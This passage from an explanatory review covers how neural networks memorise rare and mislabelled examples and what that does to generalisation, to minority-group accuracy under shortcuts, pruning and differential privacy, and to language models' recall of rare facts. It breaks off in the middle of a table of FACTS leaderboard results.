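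The theorem also assumes that groups do not overlap and that all members of a group have the same label. Strictly, it requires the learner to fit singletons, which the learner can sometimes do without memorising them. If the collection has one photograph of a storm petrel, labelled "flies", the rule that birds fly already gives the right answer. Memorisation is necessary only when the rest of the data does not predict the label, as with a lone photograph of a penguin, for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

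Arpit and colleagues concluded that learning doesn't depend on memorisation, because regularisation could make networks worse at fitting noise without reducing their accuracy on new images. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks must still have memorised a good deal, because they fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78% of new images right. With two of the regularisation methods, networks reached only about 97% accuracy on the real training labels. Those were also the two methods for which accuracy on new images clearly fell as the networks became worse at fitting random labels.

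### When the label may be wrong

A group's only photograph might also have the wrong label. Feldman shows that the learner should still fit it as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other. Not fitting it then raises the expected error by τ₁ times the difference between the probability of the given label and that of the next most likely one. The learner will sometimes fit a wrong label and misclassify the rest of that group, but on average fitting reduces its error.

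Whether a lone exception meets this condition depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 1% of bird species are flightless, and that the collection contains one photograph of an unfamiliar species, labelled "does not fly". If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that this bird really is flightless is

0.01 × 0.999 / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

and the learner should fit the label. If 5% of labels are wrong, the same calculation gives 16%, and the learner should keep to the rule. The break-even point comes when errors are as common as flightless species. So the case for memorising is weakest for exceptions to a strong rule in carelessly labelled data, unless something in the photograph, such as very small wings, also suggests that the bird cannot fly.

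Fitting a wrong label is more clearly harmful when the training data contains many similar examples with correct labels. A learner gains nothing by memorising the wrong label of one sparrow among hundreds, and it may then misclassify similar sparrows. Feldman argues that standard benchmarks contain few such errors. Developers who tune their methods for accuracy on these benchmarks therefore end up with methods that memorise aggressively.

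### Tracing a right answer to one training image

The theorem describes an idealised learner, but it makes a prediction about real networks. If memorised singletons help with other members of their groups, there should be many new images that a network gets right only because of one particular training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for such pairs by extending the memorisation score to two images:

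influence of i on j = P(network trained with image i labels test image j correctly) − P(network trained without i labels j correctly)

They could estimate this from the networks they had already trained to measure memorisation, 2,000 for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each network classifies every test image, so the same runs provide an estimate for every pair of training and test images.

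They first checked whether memorised images were useful as a group. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included outliers and wrong labels. If most of them had been useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random images did.

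The search for pairs tests the theory more directly. Feldman and Zhang counted a training image and a test image as a pair when both belonged to the same class, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. They chose 0.15 by running the whole CIFAR-100 search twice. At that threshold, about 82% of the pairs found in one search also appeared in the other.

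| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in at least one pair | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images in exactly one pair | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100, the team removed all the training images that belonged to a pair, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the full test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That accounts for almost all of the overall drop, so the removed images did little for the rest of the test set.

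Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Such pairs are especially common in CIFAR-100, and memorising the training image helps only because the test set contains a near-copy. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs. The figures also leave out weaker influences, so they could overstate or understate what memorisation contributes.

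Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, but a shortcut that Feldman and Zhang tried missed almost all the memorised images. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random portions of the data. This was 720 times faster per network, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

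### Film reviews that praise before they condemn

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for the same effects in text. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic.

The researchers could measure how unusual the memorised film reviews were because people had already marked individual phrases as positive or negative. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative review were positive, compared with 36% in the tenth of negative reviews that the model memorised most. One of these praised a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. Memorised positive reviews had a smaller share of positive phrases than usual, 74% compared with 86%. Within a review, the most heavily memorised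 words tended to be those that suggested the wrong label. Like penguins, these reviews are exceptions to a usual rule, in this case that praise indicates a positive review.

Removing the 30% of reviews with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy on new reviews by 1.44 percentage points, while removing 30% at random lowered it by 0.70. Removing the most memorised examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal did in the other two tasks.

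This evidence is weaker than that from the image experiments. Zheng and Jiang used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example from the slope and curvature of the loss, instead of retraining the model without each example. They chose this method because it let them easily trace a memorisation score to individual words. Usynin and colleagues prefer methods based on retraining, because influence functions rest on assumptions that deep networks violate, and their estimates often agree poorly with the results of leaving an example out. However, Zheng and Jiang repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10 images and found the same pattern that retraining had shown on other image collections. They did not search for pairs, so their study supports the claim that memorised text examples are useful but does not show which new examples each one helps.

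### Combining features seen only once

In Feldman's argument, a memorised example helps only with new cases of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that a memorised example can also help with combinations that never occurred in training.

The theory covers linear models, which calculate an answer by adding up the values of the features present. Suppose that many training examples contain only common features, and that these are enough to work out that A is worth 2 and B is worth 3. One example contains A and a rare feature C, with the answer 7, so C must be worth 5. Another contains B and a rare feature D, with the answer 4, so D must be worth 1. A model that fits both examples exactly will give the right answer, 6, for a new case that contains C and D, although each appeared only once and they never appeared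 together.

This works as long as most examples contain at most one rare feature. If C and D always appeared together, the model could learn their total but not their separate values. Noise in the training answers makes the learned values of rare features less accurate, so the error on a new case grows with the number of rare features it combines, and shrinks if those features appeared more often in training.

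Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by training neural networks to add the numbers represented by three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits. Ten were unfamiliar handwritten characters, each standing for a number from 0 to 9 and appearing in only one training example. Every test case contained two of these characters. Three of the networks processed each image separately and then combined the results, either by adding them up or with one or two further trained layers. A fourth mixed the three images from its first layer onwards.

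| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, results added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, one further layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two further layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only those that processed the images separately could combine the rare characters. Weight decay raised their training loss only slightly, from about 0.001 or less to between 0.02 and 0.05, but multiplied their test loss by about 5 to 16. A developer who watched only the average training loss would hardly notice how much worse the network had become on test data.

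The test was limited because it reused the same ten character images, so the networks had to combine them but did not have to recognise new drawings of them. The successful networks were also designed to analyse each image separately, and a network that has to discover the parts of a problem for itself might do much worse. Combining features can also spread errors. If the only example with feature C had a wrong answer, the model would get C wrong in every new combination. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation can do harm when rare features are mislabelled.

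### Why filters throw away rare cases

Developers often clean a training set by discarding the examples that a network finds hardest, on the assumption that many of them are errors. Jiang and colleagues provide a way to examine what such a filter removes. Their consistency score measures how well the rest of the data predicts an example's label:

consistency of an example = average over training-set sizes of P(network trained without the example gives its label)

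For the smaller collections, the researchers trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. A typical photograph of a car has a high score because even a small training set contains enough similar cars. A photograph of an unusual chair may have a low score however large the training set is. The score is closely related to memorisation, because networks usually fit nearly all their training examples and so have to memorise those that networks rarely predict correctly from the rest of the data.

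The consistency score also helps explain why filters based on loss work. When many examples support the same answer, their training steps push the weights in the same direction, and the network learns them quickly. Jiang and colleagues tested a measure that takes little compute, the average probability the network has given to the correct label so far in a single training run. It ranked images in nearly the same order as the consistency score, with a correlation that reached about 0.9. So an example whose loss stays high for much of training usually has little support from the rest of the data.

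The correct label of the only penguin in a dataset has as little support from other examples as a wrong label does. Suppose a collection of 100,000 images contains 1,000 wrong labels and 4,000 valid rare cases, and the loss is equally high for both. Discarding the 1,000 images with the highest loss would remove about 200 errors and 800 valid rare cases. A developer who used this method to remove all the errors would also discard all the rare cases.

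A filter can remove errors before it removes rare cases if the errors have even less support in the data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, by removing the images with the lowest consistency scores and training new networks on the rest. Accuracy on new images rose at first because most of the lowest-scoring images had wrong labels. The images with the next-lowest scores were rare but correctly labelled, and accuracy fell once the team had removed about 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing images at random. A filter that helps with one collection can therefore be useless or harmful with another that has fewer errors.

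Tests with artificial errors can make filters look safer than they are. When Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images and then picked out the quarter that the network learned most slowly, more than 95% of those were images they had relabelled. But most images are typical, so most of the random errors fell on images that had many similar, correctly labelled images to contradict them. The team also knew exactly how many errors to look for. Real errors tend to fall on unusual images, which have few similar images to contradict a wrong label.

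Usynin and colleagues point out that a useful rare example and a mislabelled one can both have high memorisation scores, but only the useful one makes the network more accurate on some new case. A developer can therefore also separate them by measuring how each affects accuracy on other images, but only with correctly labelled test images of the same rare kind. If the only photograph of a bird species is in the training set, removing it will not change the measured accuracy, so a person who recognises the bird will have to check the label.

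## Minority groups under shortcuts, compression and privacy limits

Discarding hard examples can remove a rare group from the training data. But a network can also fail a group whose training examples it has fitted perfectly, with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose it gets 99% right on 95% of cases and 60% right on the other 5%:

overall accuracy = 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

If accuracy on the small group fell to 40%, overall accuracy would still be about 96%. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, measure accuracy on each, and report the lowest figure as the worst-group accuracy.

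### Birds on the wrong background

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't part of the task. Most photographs of cows show grass, for example, so a network can learn to look for grass instead of cows.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an image dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a water or land background. The network must classify the bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background.

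| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these pictures correctly. The other 240 are exceptions to the background rule but not to any rule about birds, because a puffin looks the same in a bamboo forest as anywhere else.

The team took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. It reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training set. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst group. A similar gap appeared on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

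*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training but did badly on new members of those groups. In the most extreme results, they got nearly every new majority case right and nearly every new minority case wrong.

### Why the wrong rule survives

One explanation is that the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose some birds are hard to make out, so a rule based on the bird's shape gets 10% of the training pictures wrong. A network that uses this rule has to memorise about 480 pictures to fit the whole training set, compared with 240 if it uses the background rule.

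Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for linear models in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example requires extra weight. If the model uses the shortcut, the squared size of its weights grows with the number of minority examples. If it uses a noisier feature that is relevant to the task, the squared size grows with the total number of examples. The theorem applies when minority examples make up at most one in 2,001, and in that case a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group. Under similar conditions, a model too small to memorise the examples misclassifies less than a quarter of the worst group.

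The team also trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, giving each group equal weight in the loss. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Large networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, even though their average accuracy was higher. Without the equal weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so using a small network is not enough by itself.

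In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that memorising the exceptions to a shortcut removes the evidence against it. They simulated a task of telling cows from camels, in which the background matched the animal in 90% of training examples and was easier to learn than the animal itself. When the inputs contained only the animal and the background, the model learned the background first, but then had to learn to use the animal to fit the remaining 10%, and it did well on new cases. When each input also had its own random features, the model used those to fit the remaining 10% and kept the background rule.

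The loss function explains why training doesn't correct this later. Let m be the strength of the network's output in favour of the correct label, negative if the answer is wrong. With the loss that most classifiers use for two classes, an example pushes on the output with strength

push = 1 / (1 + e^m)

When the network misclassifies a picture of a puffin in a forest, with m = −2, the picture's push is 0.88. Once the network has memorised the picture and m has reached 5, the push is 0.007, so the picture then does very little to make the network rely more on birds' shapes.

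In Farné and colleagues' model, the best outcome was to store an exception without disturbing the rule. When the learned rule is a shortcut, some disturbance would be useful, because the rule is wrong.

### When stored examples help new ones

This result is consistent with Feldman's finding that accurate learning can require memorisation. Memorising an example helps a network classify new members of the same group when the features it used to store the example recur in them. A memorised kakapo helps the network recognise the next one because the two birds look alike. But if the network memorised a puffin on land by the arrangement of bamboo stems behind it, that won't help it recognise another puffin on land.

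Bayat and colleagues show both outcomes in a curve-fitting experiment with noisy labels. They varied only the strength of each example's individual features. With weak features, the model learned the true curve and used the individual features to fit the noise. With features ten times as strong, it learned only part of the curve and memorised the rest. Without individual features, it could fit the noise only by bending the curve, and it did badly on new points. They call the first case good memorisation and relate it to Feldman's work.

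The stored examples in Waterbirds also have some use. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then tested the networks on new Waterbirds pictures and on birds against plain grey.

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
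|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Having 5% of exceptions in training nearly doubled worst-group accuracy compared with having none. The network therefore learned something from them that applied to new pictures, although the experiment doesn't show whether this was useful memorisation or a partial change of rule. The 73.8% is higher than the 60.0% that Sagawa's team measured. Results for ordinary training on Waterbirds vary widely between studies, partly because teams tune and stop training differently, so comparisons are safest within one study.

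Learning can sometimes continue after memorisation. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) proposes making a language model memorise data by rote and then fine-tuning it on the meaning, so that it can generalise from what it has stored. But this requires a second stage of training, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't get.

Using a shortcut can even minimize average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and the loss on new data of the same kind as the training data. If 95% of future waterbirds will also be on water, the background helps identify them. Developers who want better worst-group accuracy should therefore expect to lose some average accuracy.

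### Retraining the last layer

In Kirichenko's grey-background test, all the networks recognised birds about equally well. They had learned the birds' shapes but gave too much weight to the background when both were present. Their earlier training on ImageNet may have taught them about shapes, but the team found similar results with networks trained from scratch on simpler images.

Their remedy keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, which combines the features into an answer. This takes only minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models. But it requires a small set of extra pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, so somebody has to label the backgrounds or collect the rare combinations.

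Last-layer retraining seems to work because the extra data is better balanced across groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that retraining was no better than ordinary training when the extra set had the same mixture of groups as the training set, but greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the extra set was better balanced.

The method also fails if the earlier layers don't preserve the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves, an easy digit above and a harder picture below. When the lower half showed a car or a truck, they could not recover the vehicle information accurately if the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but they could if 5% or even 1% of the training images were exceptions. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*,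 point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

A developer who knows the groups before training can reweight the examples so that every group contributes equally to the loss. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Reweighting has little lasting effect on a network that can memorise. The larger weight multiplies the example's effect on training updates by 62, but the network can cancel that by raising its output for the example by about 4, since e⁴·¹ ≈ 62. For linear models that fit all their training data, Sagawa and Raghunathan's team showed that unregularised training reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

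Removing pictures from the larger groups works better. If a developer keeps 56 pictures from each Waterbirds group, the background rule is wrong for 112 of the remaining 224. The shape rule, with an error rate of 10%, is wrong for about 22, so a network that learns it now has fewer exceptions to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on reweighted data. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. But the method discarded 96.6% of the CelebA training data, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in the 2019 study had an average error of about 5%.

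In that earlier study, Sagawa and Hashimoto's team used another approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. After each step, the program increases the influence of high-loss groups, so later steps improve them more. With standard settings, this made no difference on CelebA, because the network soon fitted every group, leaving none with a high training loss. The team then limited memorisation, either by making weight decay 10,000 times as strong or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives their results for the worst group in Waterbirds.

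| Setting | Ordinary training: old / new pictures | Group DRO: old / new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 100% / 60.0% | 100% / 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% |
| One pass | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% |

Under ordinary training, the stronger limits caused absorption, as in the two-weight model. With group DRO, the network still had to reduce the loss on the small group but could no longer do so just by memorising it. Strong weight decay also helped group DRO on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group reached 86.7%. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, early stopping helped but strong weight decay did not.

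Even with strong weight decay, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

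Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the labels can be imperfect. When the team defined the CelebA groups using "wearing lipstick" instead of sex, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. A developer also needs enough rare cases in a separate validation set to choose the settings. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, which the team acknowledges makes tuning easier than usual.

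Other methods estimate which examples are exceptions. Bayat and colleagues train two networks on different halves of the data and test each one on the other half. They then train a final network with more emphasis on the examples the first two got wrong. Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on a collection of online comments. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies likely exceptions after training by measuring how sensitive the network is to small disturbances. Rebalancing with these estimates raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

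These methods avoid the work of labelling groups, but they probably have trouble, as filters do, telling rare cases from mislabelled ones, so they may emphasise both.

### What pruning removes

Developers often compress a network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning sets many of its weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each one less precisely.

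The two-weight model suggests how pruning could affect exceptions. If penguins have twenty distinctive features, a network without weight decay can store the exception as twenty weights of −0.1, which together outweigh the general weight of 1. Spreading the exception across many weights protected it against weight decay, but pruning the smallest weights first would remove all twenty before the general one. The network would then answer "flies" for every penguin, with little change in overall accuracy.

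Pruning in practice is gentler, because training usually continues while weights are being removed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues compared 30 networks pruned this way at each level of pruning with 30 unpruned ones. They tested whether accuracy on each ImageNet class changed by more or less than overall accuracy, and counted the test images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones.

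| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a new answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At the 5% significance level the team used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone, so the figure for 30% pruning is weak evidence. The effect is clear at higher pruning levels. Some classes did better relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

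The images whose answers changed after pruning seem to be a mixture of exceptions, ambiguous images and labelling errors, much like the mixture that Feldman and Zhang found among memorised images. Even unpruned networks got only about 40% of the images affected by pruning right. When 85 people inspected a sample of images, they judged that 20% of the affected ones had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Many of the affected images showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab.

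Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, looked at groups of people in CelebA. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy in recognising blond hair from 94.7% to 93.4%. The team reports relative changes in the error rates, which give these approximate figures:

| Error | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Other men called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
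| Other women called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The evidence that pruning harms the rarest group most is weaker than the relative increases in error suggest. Hooker's team emphasises the first two rows, where the error rate rose by half for men and by only 6% for women. But the rare group is blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set, compared with 14% for blond women. Pruning made the network miss about 5 more in every 100 blond men and 8 more in every 100 blond women. The network already missed most blond men before pruning, so fewer were left for it to start missing. The results by age fit the claim better, as the error rate rose from 5.7% to 7.8% for older people and from 5.2% to 6.2% for younger people, who were the larger group.

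Quantisation did less damage. Storing an ImageNet model's weights as 8-bit numbers affected 119 to 144 classes, depending on the method. Quantisation can still cause changes that an average hides. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested compressed language models and found that overall bias scores could miss new bias on questions where the original model had shown none, so it recommends comparing answers question by question. The study examined biased answers, not rare groups in the training data, so it supports Hooker's warning about averages but not the claim about rarity.

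Hooker and colleagues' proposed remedy is also to compare answers. A developer collects the cases on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree and asks an expert to inspect them. This doesn't require knowing the groups in advance, and in CelebA the less common attributes appeared disproportionately often among these cases. However, the team trained dozens of networks to find the cases reliably. If every network fits all the training images perfectly, there are also no disagreements on those images to inspect.

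### Limits on what one example can change

Developers who train on private data may want to limit memorisation deliberately, so that nobody can learn from the network whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. For any two training sets that differ in one example, and any set of possible results of training, it requires

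P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is tiny and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. This directly restricts Feldman's memorisation score. Suppose networks trained without a certain penguin label it correctly 10% of the time. With ε = 1, networks trained with it can do so at most about 27% of the time, so its score can't exceed 0.17. In practice ε is often larger. At ε = 6.23, the multiplier is about 500, and the guarantee hardly restricts the score at all. The training method can still make rare cases harder to learn.

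The usual method changes each step of gradient descent in two ways. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers that gives the direction and strength of its push on every weight. The program first shortens any gradient longer than a limit S, which is called clipping:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, S / length of gradient)

It then sums the clipped gradients in the batch and adds enough random noise to each weight's total to hide the contribution of any one example.

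Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested clipping and noise on MNIST's handwritten digits, with S = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.8. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. After clipping, the gradients from the 8s could add up to a norm of at most 2 or 3, not far above the noise, while those from the 2s could add up to as much as 28.

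Clipping also removes the advantage that larger gradients normally give rare examples. Early in ordinary training, the network did worse on the 8s than on the other digits, so the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the others. Clipping shortens the gradients of both groups to a length of 1.

Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s. With only one of the two, it still recognised 93% of the 8s. With both, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. The researchers suggest that large gradients can overcome noise and that small clipped ones can still add up without noise, but that small gradients combined with noise make too little progress. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

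Rarity was only part of the reason for the low score. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the digit 8 because the network most often failed to recognise it even without privacy limits. They also trained a network to identify broad classes of plants and animals. The private version nearly matched the ordinary one on the common classes and did significantly worse on the smaller ones, although it did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare.

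The researchers found the same kind of gap between groups of people. One network learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced its accuracy more for darker-skinned faces. In another test, networks judged whether tweets were positive or negative after training on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training hardly affected accuracy on the first group of tweets but clearly reduced it on the second. That task was artificial, however, because 90% of the tweets contained an emoji that revealed the answer, which the researchers had added to speed up training.

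Reweighting is not an easy fix here because the privacy guarantee depends on no example pushing with a strength above S. An example that counts 62 times could push with a strength of 62 × S, so the developer would have to add more noise or accept less privacy. Collecting examples from more members of the group avoids this problem, because each new example adds its own push of up to S.

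## Rare facts and unusual cases in language models

A person's birthday neither follows a rule nor breaks one. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict it, so a language model can learn it only from text that mentions it. In this respect, birthdays resemble the coin-toss labels that Farné and colleagues called facts.

A model that doesn't know a person's birthday can still answer fluently, because the form of the answer follows rules. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The result is called a base model. From many sentences about birthdays, the model learns that "was born on" comes before a date. If it has no information about someone, it spreads its probability over the possible dates, and whichever date it produces looks as plausible as the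 correct one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked ChatGPT for the title of his dissertation, it gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

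### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how often a fact must appear in the training text before a model can answer a question about it. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. These counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents the team sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

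People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare questions were not simply harder. The team also retrained a smaller model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The model's accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents. Accuracy on questions with few documents was already low and could not fall much, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about the value of a single document.

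Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need at least a quadrillion weights, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. Later results suggest that forecast was too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model can get a fact wrong because it never stored it or because it stored it but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than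 half the time on either task.

The researchers tested recall by removing the passage and asking four questions, two of them in reverse. For example, one question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models could write out their reasoning before answering, they still failed on 11–12%.

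Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one task but as recalled only if it succeeded on four. Comparing rare and popular facts avoids this problem, since the same definitions apply to both. The table compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
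|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Rarity therefore greatly reduced recall but had little effect on storage. Across the models designed for it, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored fact, and that models rarely work out a fact from others. Results on reverse questions fit this explanation. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts on reverse questions and 83% on direct ones, but reasoning narrowed the gap to 2 percentage points. When models could choose the answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

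A model's size mostly affects how many facts it stores. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the model with 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of the errors.

These results probably don't extend to the rarest facts. A Wikipedia page with few visitors may still have many copies on the web, whereas a birthday may appear in only one obituary. Reasoning also doesn't always help. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) includes questions such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, got 73.7% right, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, got 75.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

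### Search as an external store

A search tool gives a model something like the list of irregular verbs in Pinker's account. Rare facts stay outside the weights, so adding one cannot cause spillover. Kandpal and colleagues tried an early version, in which a keyword search added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. Accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare ones. But the model could only use what the search found, and the search was slightly worse at finding rare facts.

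In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on answering questions from memory and with a search tool. "Declined" in the table means the model did not attempt an answer.

| Model | From memory: correct | From memory: declined | With search: correct | With search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
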